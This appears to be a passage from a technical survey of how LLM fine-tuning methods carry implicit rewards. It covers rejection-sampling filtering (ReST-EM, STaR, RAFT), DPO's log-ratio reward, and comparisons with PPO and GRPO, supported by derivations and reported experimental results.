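The factor p(y)^k equals exp(k log p(y)). The optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), so k rounds of filtering produce exactly the policy that KL-penalized RL would reach with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/k. Each extra round acts like a smaller β. Stopping after a few rounds has the effect of a penalty on distance from the original model, though the training code contains no such penalty. Three rounds give a policy close to the one for β = 0.2 with the plain pass rate as reward, whose probabilities were 0.06, 0.16 and 0.78. Filtering gives A a lower probability because the log scale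 penalizes low pass rates more heavily.

For math problems with known answers, every p(y) is 0 or 1, so p(y)^k equals p(y) and a second ideal round changes nothing. Repetition still helps in practice, because the second model may solve problems that the first never solved in a few dozen samples, and later rounds can remove errors left by imperfect fitting.

### ReST-EM and expectation-maximization

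Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, derived the repeated filter from expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the response that leads to a success. They call their method ReST-EM, after EM and the earlier procedure ReST.

Suppose that response y succeeds with probability p(y). The goal is to raise the log of the model's overall chance of success, which is the log of its average pass rate. For any distribution q over responses,

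$$\log\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log p(y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

EM raises the right-hand side by alternating two steps. The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the best q. The right-hand side is then the KL-penalized RL objective with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1, so the best q is the current model's probabilities multiplied by the pass rates and rescaled. Sampling and filtering draws responses from exactly this q. The maximization step holds q fixed and adjusts the model. Only the KL term depends on the model, and minimizing it is the same as running SFT on the kept responses. Neither step can lower the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal after each expectation step, so an ideal run never lowers the log pass rate summed over the training prompts.

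Because of the logarithm, raising the success rate from 5% to 10% on one problem counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on another. Ordinary RL on the expected reward would give the second improvement ten times as much weight. The weighting in actual data sets falls between the two. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each math problem and kept at most 10 correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate.

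Singh and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH benchmark for training. The largest model scored 41% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, which suggests that sampling from a better model helps more than taking more samples from the old one, though the difference is small. On 2,342 programming problems, the second round lowered test results while training results kept rising, and they suspect overfitting to the small set of problems.

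ReST-EM always fine-tunes the original model, even though the latest model generates the training data. The ideal endpoint is the same whichever model training starts from. In practice, restarting from the original model gave similar scores on the training task but much better scores on a different set of programming problems.

| Method | How it finds better responses | Source of the verdicts | Model that each round trains |
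|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | tree search | simulated games | a new network |
| STaR | one attempt, then one with a hint | known answers | the original model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 random samples | known answers or test cases | the original model |
| RAFT | several random samples | reward model or verifier | the current model |

### STaR, line by line

The self-taught reasoner, STaR, predates ReST-EM. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, but large collections of written-out reasoning were expensive to produce. They had questions with known answers, about ten worked examples to put in the prompt, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One round of their algorithm goes as follows:

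1. For every question, the current model writes a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and then an answer. It takes the most probable token at each point, so each question gets a single attempt.
2. The model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt and writes a rationale that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
3. The program keeps the first-attempt rationales whose final answer matches the data set's answer.
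4. For the questions that the first attempt got wrong, it keeps the hinted rationales that end in the correct answer, and it removes the hint from the prompt, as if the model had needed no help.
5. SFT trains the original model on everything kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

The rounds continue until performance stops improving.

No reward appears in these steps, but the paper states one. It says that STaR "can be seen as an approximation to an RL-style policy gradient objective" and defines that objective as the expected number of correct answers:

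$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,a)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\left[\mathbf{1}(a = a_i^{*})\right]$$

Here c is a rationale, a is the answer that follows it, and a\* is the known answer to question x. The indicator 1(a = a\*) is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, which makes it a selection reward. Step 3 of the algorithm applies this reward by deleting the samples with wrong answers.

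Zelikman and colleagues name two ways their method approximates the policy gradient. First, it takes the most probable token, which reduces the randomness of the gradient estimate but biases which rationales the model explores. A correct solution that is only the model's second choice never enters the data. Second, it takes many gradient steps on the same batch. To avoid overfitting, the method also restarts from the original model in every round, which is a further departure from the policy gradient.

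The results date from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to give answers directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
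| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned to give answers directly | 73.0% | – |

Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaSTaR* that the developers of two later reasoning models trained with RL, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, included a STaR stage in their pipelines.

### A verdict on the answer alone

STaR evaluates each response only by whether its final answer matches the one in the data set, so whoever wrote those answers set the standard for every response in advance. The algorithm never checks the reasoning itself, because Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

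How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer. In column addition, a wrong intermediate step nearly always makes the sum wrong. On a multiple-choice question with five options, an irrelevant rationale still gets a reward of 1 about a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues drew more varied samples instead of giving hints, the model produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On addition problems, its written steps eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect the reasoning in kept samples, and found that a version of STaR that favored harder questions kept 9% more flawed rationales, on average, than a baseline without that preference.

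Repeated filtering can nevertheless remove bad steps that are never penalized. In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) analyze a small example with two reasoning steps and two possible results at each step. The second step depends only on the result of the first, so two wrong steps cancel out and give the correct answer. Suppose the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%, and the filter keeps both kinds. Only right steps appear in 69% (36/52) of the kept rationales. A model that matches the kept data at each step then gets each step right 69% of the time, and the process repeats.

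| Model | Each step right | Correct answers | Kept rationales with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| After 1 round | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| After 2 rounds | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| After 3 rounds | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |

This example also shows why several rounds can help even when the check stays the same. The model chooses the second step without seeing how it reached the first result, so it cannot copy the kept data exactly, and each round removes only some of the errors.

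The model's reasoning improves because it starts out more likely to take right steps than wrong ones. If it starts at 40% instead of 60%, a case that the theorem excludes, the same arithmetic favors wrong steps. After three rounds, 93% of the model's answers are correct, but 96% of its steps are wrong. Both outcomes earn the same selection reward. For longer chains of reasoning, Chang and colleagues prove that the filter improves every step if the model starts above chance at all of them, or at all but one. If it starts at chance on two or more steps, the ideal process does not improve. They trained GPT-2 and two other small models on short tasks such as converting numbers to binary. The results roughly followed the predictions, though real networks improved somewhat faster because they exaggerated the most frequent patterns in the data.

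### What the hint changes

The hint in STaR gives the model information about the answer instead of judging what the model wrote, but it leaves the reward unchanged. It changes the distribution of samples, which now come from the model with the hint in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues describe this as "an off-policy estimate" of the same objective.

If the hinted model wrote each rationale exactly as often as it appears among the unhinted model's correct attempts, the hint would only make sampling faster. The kept data would be the same as from unlimited unhinted sampling and filtering, but a question that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts would need one hinted attempt instead of thousands of ordinary ones.

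Real hinted models do not match that distribution. Let q(y|x) be the probability of a response with the hint. An exact correction would weight each kept response by π_θ(y|x)/q(y|x), but STaR gives them all the same weight. At the first gradient step, SFT on the hinted data therefore acts like a policy gradient with the reward

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\,\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where v is the pass-or-fail verdict. A correct rationale that the model writes 20% of the time with the hint and 0.1% of the time without it gets a reward of 200. This favors arguments that are easy to write for someone who already knows the conclusion.

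The filter also rejects few hinted attempts, because a model given the correct answer will usually repeat it, whatever reasoning comes before. The known answer still determines the training data, but mainly through the prompt. The check afterwards removes only attempts that don't repeat the answer given in the hint.

The evidence on whether hints help is mixed. On CommonsenseQA, hints supplied rationales for another 8.5% of the training questions and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. On GSM8K, they supplied rationales for another 0.5% of the questions and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM after preliminary experiments in which hints substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for math because hints lowered performance.

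### The objection that STaR is not a policy gradient

Chang and colleagues dispute the comparison between STaR and policy-gradient methods. They grant that both can start from a pre-trained model and receive a reward only at the end, but write that "their training dynamics differ fundamentally". They add that convergence proofs for policy gradients concern the expected reward and do not guarantee that intermediate reasoning steps improve.

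The first part of the objection is right about the algorithm. STaR fits a fixed batch closely, restarts from the original model and, when it uses hints, samples from a different distribution, so its path through training can differ greatly from a policy gradient's, even if both start in the same direction.

The second part is weaker. In the two-step example, let a₁ and a₂ be the chances of getting the first and second steps right. The expected reward is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and its derivative with respect to a₁ is 2a₂ − 1, which is positive when the second step is right more than half the time. A policy gradient would therefore also make right steps more common when the model starts above chance, and less common when it starts below. Both methods improve the reasoning in this example for the same reason.

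The objection also does not remove the reward. Chang and colleagues define a reward of 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise, and they prove that their version of STaR increases the expected reward. They disagree with Zelikman and colleagues about how closely the method follows a particular RL algorithm.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

If a developer drew new samples after every gradient step, each step would be the first on its samples, and repeated filtering would follow the policy gradient for a selection reward throughout training, except in how it weights the prompts. How often the developer resamples should therefore affect how closely filtering follows the policy gradient in practice. Two experiments fall near opposite ends of the range of resampling frequencies.

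Xiong and colleagues compared algorithms on math problems, sampling new responses at every iteration for well over a hundred iterations. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000. They tuned every algorithm separately and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per test problem. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 23.6%. Rejection sampling with clipped ratios, which they call RAFT++, raised that by 32.5 points and GRPO raised it by 32.7, so a method that trains only on successes achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain.

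Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's late lead to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and once it was low, progress slowed, because a model that keeps writing the same solutions rarely finds new ones. Some of this narrowing is intended, since the filter removes wrong answers. But with a fixed check, an ideal round leaves the relative probabilities of the correct solutions unchanged, so any loss of variety among them comes from finite samples and imperfect fitting. On a smaller LLaMA model, Xiong and colleagues reduced the problem without using failures by letting the ratio rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2 before clipping it. This kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

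Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the other extreme, in which the developer samples only once. The task was to answer procedurally generated questions about lists of integers, with at most 100 training questions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO and rejection sampling used the same questions and the same verifier. On the 73 questions that the starting model solved sometimes but not always, the results were:

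| Training | Times the samples came from a newly updated model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 0 | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 2 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 299 | 77.8% |

GRPO drew more samples in this comparison, but it also led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of questions where the sample totals were equal. Repeating the filter three times recovered about 30% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from more frequent resampling, learning from failures, comparing responses to the same question, or a higher learning rate. The experiment does not separate their effects. The results cover one artificial task with three runs per method, and re-running the same test on another machine could shift accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

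Unlike Singh and colleagues, Chaudhry also put rejection sampling at a disadvantage by keeping every correct response, with no limit per question, so easy questions dominated the training data. About a third of the questions in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. GRPO gained most on the hard test questions, solving between 41% and 58% of them, compared with 29% for the starting model and at most 30% for one round of filtering.

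Both methods received the same verdicts, so the gap cannot come from one having a reward and the other lacking one. Chaudhry also ran GRPO with two other rewards, using the same questions and settings. Rewarding correct answers gave 78.7% accuracy. Rewarding answers in the right format, whether or not they were correct, gave 63.7%, and with random rewards accuracy fell to 47.7%.

Papers still label repeated filtering differently. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as an alternative to traditional RL, and says in the next sentence that RAFT ranks responses "using the rewards". *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT as a special case of the basic policy-gradient algorithm with rewards of 1 and 0. Xiong and colleagues call RAFT "arguably the most basic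 RL algorithm" for fine-tuning language models.

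## The reward function inside direct preference optimization

The DPO loss contains a reward function, written in terms of the model's own probabilities. This differs from filtering, which applies its reward function before training starts and so leaves it out of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's reward function by combining the Bradley-Terry model of human choices with the KL-penalized objective, both of which are parts of ordinary RLHF.

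### Deriving the loss

Suppose a rater compares two responses to a prompt x and prefers y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that choice as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Standard RLHF fits a reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, then runs RL. DPO merges the two stages:

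1. For any reward function r, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective is π_r = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z.
2. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x), which is the log-ratio reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
3. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula cancels it.
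4. The formula now gives the probability of the rater's choice in terms of π_r and π_ref alone. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π_r and taking the negative log gives the loss, where r̂ is the current model's log-ratio reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref).

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The third step cancels Z(x), which makes the method practical because nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. The result is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the log-ratio reward in place of a separate network's output. Z(x) would not have canceled if raters had scored each response on an absolute scale.

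### What an update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight that is larger the more r̂ favors the loser. At the start of training, every log ratio is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once r̂ is 3 higher for the winner than for the loser, the weight is about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. If r̂ is 3 lower for the winner, the weight is about 0.95. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler method without these weights could make the model produce degenerate text.

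As with filtering, if the pairs are fresh samples from the reference model, the first DPO step, averaged over pairs and labels, points in the same direction as a policy gradient step. The reward in that policy gradient is a response's win rate, which is how often it would beat another sample from the reference model. Later DPO steps reuse the same pairs and diverge from the policy gradient.

### Where the verdict enters

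Before training starts, someone has to label one response in each pair as the winner. Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline that samples two responses per prompt from the reference model and collects human preferences between them. In practice, developers often reuse public data sets of response pairs that other models wrote.

The labels can also come from an explicit reward function. One of the original DPO experiments trained a model to write positive film reviews. Before training, a sentiment classifier scored the responses, and the higher-scoring one in each pair became the winner. The training loop then used these labels without a reward model.

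Swapping the labels y_w and y_l in every pair reverses the sign of the reward that best fits the data, even though the code, the responses and the reference model stay the same. The trained model then prefers the responses that the raters disliked.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot distinguish

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between their rewards, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. The best policy also stays the same, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the extra factor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can identify a class of equivalent reward functions, but not a specific function within it.

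They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every such class contains a reward of the log-ratio form. So restricting the reward to a log ratio does not limit which preferences it can represent. The log-ratio reward is the member of the class for which Z(x) = 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)=1$$

In the three-answer example, if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A, B and C could have strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An answer's strength is the exponential of its reward, and its chance of beating another answer is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. C therefore beats A 82% of the time (0.9/1.1), C beats B 64% of the time and B beats A 71% of the time.

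| Answer | Strength | Log of strength | Log-ratio reward with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.74 |

The last two columns differ by 0.84 in every row, so they give the same predictions about raters. Changing the scale of the rewards would change those predictions. Doubling the rewards, for example, would raise C's chance of beating A from 82% to 95%, which enough comparisons would reveal.

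The constant can differ between prompts, so log-ratio rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If an answer to one question scores 0.7 and an answer to another scores 0.2, the first is not necessarily better.

### How DPO can match filtering

The log of an answer's strength is also the reward found earlier for one ideal round of filtering with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Ideal DPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by the answer's strength to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the same model as one ideal round of filtering when β = 1, and three rounds when β = 1/3.

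| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO with β = 1, or one round of filtering | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DPO with β = 1/3, or three rounds of filtering | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| DPO with β = 1 on pairs of one pass and one fail | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The last row shows that the match depends on how the developer makes the pairs. Suppose she runs the pass-or-fail check on two sampled answers and keeps the pair only if exactly one passes, labeling that one the winner. The labels again follow the Bradley-Terry model, but each answer's strength is now its odds of passing, p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. The same check produces a much stronger reward when used to make DPO pairs than when used to filter samples.

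If a check always gives the same result for the same response, as most programming tests do, the odds of passing are zero or infinite, so no finite reward fits the labels exactly. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the winning and losing responses grows, and β no longer limits how far an ideal run moves from the reference model.

The match with filtering assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a network that can represent any distribution over responses. The comparisons must also connect all the responses, directly or through a chain. If raters compare only A and B, and β = 1, the loss is smallest when B is 1.5 times as probable as A, whatever the probability of C. The policies (0.32, 0.48, 0.20) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) over A, B and C therefore both have the lowest possible loss. Real data sets also lack comparisons for nearly every possible response.

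### Three claims about the implicit reward

The term "implicit reward" can suggest that a DPO-trained model defines a reward function, that training fitted this function to the preferences, and that the model is the optimal policy for it.

Any two models that give every response some probability define a log-ratio reward, so it follows from algebra that the model and its reference define one. The model is also exactly optimal for that reward by construction. This is true after a single update, after training on random labels, and even before training, when the reward is zero everywhere and the best policy is to stay at the reference model, so optimality in this sense does not show that training went well.

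The data affect only how well the log-ratio reward fits the preferences. If that reward matches the one behind the raters' choices, up to a constant for each prompt, the model is also optimal for the raters' reward. If it matches only on the training pairs, the model may have learned little about what raters would prefer elsewhere.

### Rewards for single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same algebra to individual tokens. They treat the text so far as a state s and the next token as an action a. For the optimal policy π\*, the log ratio of a token is

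$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

where s' is the text with the new token added. V(s) is the value of a state, the largest expected total of future rewards minus KL penalties that any policy can achieve from there. A token's log ratio is therefore its own reward plus the change it makes to the prospects of the whole response. Over a complete response the value terms cancel, except for the value of the prompt, which equals β log Z(x).

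Many token-level rewards lead to the same preferences and the same policy. For example, moving a penalty from the last token of a sentence to the word that caused the mistake changes the rewards for those two tokens but not the total. Comparisons of whole responses therefore cannot determine the true division of reward among tokens, though the log ratios give one possible division.

To see whether that division was sensible, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The log ratios were low on the false details and stayed about the same on most other tokens. This suggests that DPO can learn from labels on whole responses which words make a response bad, but the evidence is a few hand-made examples.

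The same paper tested the model with beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses and ends with a highly probable one. In theory, searching for high probability under an optimal policy is the same as searching for high reward minus the KL penalty. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries longer and worse, a sign of the over-optimization that also affects explicit rewards.

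### How accurately the log ratio ranks new responses

A more direct test uses the log ratio as a reward model on comparisons the network never saw in training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fine-tuned three models on the same preference data, each once as an explicit reward model, with an added layer that outputs a score, and once as a DPO model, with the log ratio as the score. They trained on three data sets separately and tested each result on held-out pairs from the same data set and on five other data sets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three training sets, where guessing would score 50%.

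| Starting model | Same data set, log ratio | Same data set, explicit | Other data sets, log ratio | Other data sets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data, where the log ratio was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst. The exceptions included a Gemma-2B model trained on chatbot conversations, which ranked pairs from two of the other data sets about a point more accurately with the log ratio.

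Training therefore fits the log-ratio reward to the preferences, and the fit extends to new pairs. But both kinds of reward model lose more than 10 points when the data changes, and the log ratio's disadvantage is small compared with that loss.

### Why wording affects the log ratio more

The gap is odd, because the two kinds of reward model can start from the same network and use the same data and loss. Some researchers have suggested that the log ratio is harder to learn, since raising the reward of a good response also makes the model more likely to write it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can rank responses perfectly without learning to write good ones. A log-ratio reward can put every correct response ahead by a margin of δ even if the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most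 exp(δ/β). With δ = 3 and β = 1, that factor is about 20, so a model that was right once in a trillion attempts might still be right only about 20 times in a trillion.

They confirmed this on a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A one-billion-parameter model's log ratio identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the one-billion-parameter model wrote no valid routes itself. It was still the optimal policy for its log-ratio reward, because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy near a reference model that almost never solves the puzzle.

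Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a log ratio that depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response. Because probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of its synonyms. An update that raises the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

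A small test of this explanation used four models trained on statements with which a respondent could agree or disagree, with agreement always marked as the winner. The training data contained four agreeing and four disagreeing responses. The explicit reward models and the log ratios both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit reward models were right 100% of the time and the log ratios about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had pushed the log-ratio rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

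With ordinary preference data, the effect was smaller but still clear. The accuracies below are averages over six models with one to eight billion parameters. The reworded responses were paraphrases or translations for the chat models and similar problems from another data set for the math models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same data set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
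| General chat | reworded responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | reworded responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row goes against a general claim that log ratios are worse, and it conflicts with one of Lin and colleagues' results. They trained Gemma-2B on the same chat data and found that the explicit model scored higher on a benchmark's reasoning questions, 83.0% to 71.7%. The two papers' results are more consistent on data that resembles the training set in content but differs in style.

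### Using the log ratio to label new pairs

The log ratio is accurate enough to be useful in further training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from two models already trained with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the current model, scored them with that model's own log ratio, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a new pair for another round of DPO.

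The log ratio favored long responses so strongly that winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Subtracting 0.023 from the score for each character in a response reduced the difference to 21 characters. Some of the original labeled pairs were also mixed in, because the log ratio only approximates what raters want.

After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.69% to 20.71% for a model based on Mistral-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for one based on Llama-3-8B. This benchmark compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model and adjusts for length. Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs instead lowered the first model's rate to 4.96% and raised the second's to 21.04%. The gains may be somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues chose β for each method using results on AlpacaEval 2.

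Lin and colleagues compared both kinds of scorer in a similar procedure. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, which raised its win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%, and then labeled new pairs with either the model's log ratio or a separate reward model fitted to the original preferences. After two rounds, the win rate had risen to 11.13% with the log ratio and 13.86% with the separate reward model.

### When preferred responses lose probability

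DPO often lowers the probability of winners as well as losers. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the winners' probability. The DPO loss allows it because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the winner's log ratio falls by 2 and the loser's falls by 5, the loss improves as much as if the winner's had risen by 3 and the loser's had not changed.

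Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that some decline is unavoidable. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative once the two models differ. In the three-answer example, one ideal round with β = 1 raises the log ratios of B and C, but the average is −0.19 because the log ratio of A, which made up half of the original responses, falls by more.

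This average covers everything the reference model writes, so it can fall without the winners becoming less probable. But developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses before running DPO. If that fine-tuning works well, the winners are typical of what the reference model writes, and their log ratios must fall on average too. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, the log ratios of winners and losers both fell when supervised fine-tuning came first, although the gap between them grew. Without that step, the winners' log ratios stayed above zero.

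The lost probability must move to other responses, and DPO does not directly control which ones. In the earlier case where raters compared only A and B, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 fits their choices perfectly, although the preferred answer B has fallen from 0.30 to 0.06. This does no harm if C is good. With real models, the probability may move to responses that nobody has judged, and whether those are good depends on how the network generalizes.

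### Experiments on DPO against PPO

If the fit were perfect, DPO and RL on an explicit reward model would give the same policy. DPO did better in the early experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the film-review task, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward function. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

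Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They proved that any policy RL can find from a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other solutions. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. In the only comparison, the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but RL could not produce it, because the KL penalty for using the third response would be infinite.

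This argument depends on a response having zero probability. A language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability, and in that case the log ratio of any DPO solution is a reward function that fits the comparisons equally well. Exact RL on that reward would lead to the same policy. In practice, PPO and DPO differ in how training chooses among the solutions. PPO samples responses from the current model, including ones outside the labeled pairs, and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the pairs.

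In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of a response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them. Their experiments with language models gave these results:

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
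|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programs solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition programs solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO draws fresh samples in each cycle, which keeps the training pairs closer to what the model currently writes. On the safety task it did slightly better than PPO, but its responses were much less helpful. On APPS, both methods used the same test cases to judge programs, so PPO's lead there cannot come from better judgments. The DPO model for CodeContests wrote meaningless fragments of code. Each of its training pairs set a correct program against an incorrect one. The ideal DPO reward has no finite value in such one-sided comparisons, but the experiment does not show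 that this caused the failure.

PPO also needed careful tuning to outperform the other methods. With small batches and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues tested, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than SFT or iterative DPO solved. Part of the disagreement between the two papers may come from how well each team ran PPO.

According to Razin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that DPO usually does worse than RLHF because good responses are often easier to recognize than to write. The route-finding experiment tested only whether log ratios rank responses correctly, so it does not rule out this explanation for the difference between the trained policies. Razin and colleagues suggest that the log ratio's dependence on particular words may be another cause.

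## Whether plain imitation also carries a reward

Filtering and DPO both depend on judgments of responses. Plain SFT seems to need only demonstrations (responses for the model to imitate), and nobody judges the model's own outputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "reward-free" SFT in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Several papers nevertheless derive a reward function from it, mostly through inverse reinforcement learning.

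### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that would make observed behavior optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized it in 2000. Without further assumptions, the problem has too many solutions, since a reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, observe that every successful version adds a strong assumption. One version assumes that the demonstrator picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

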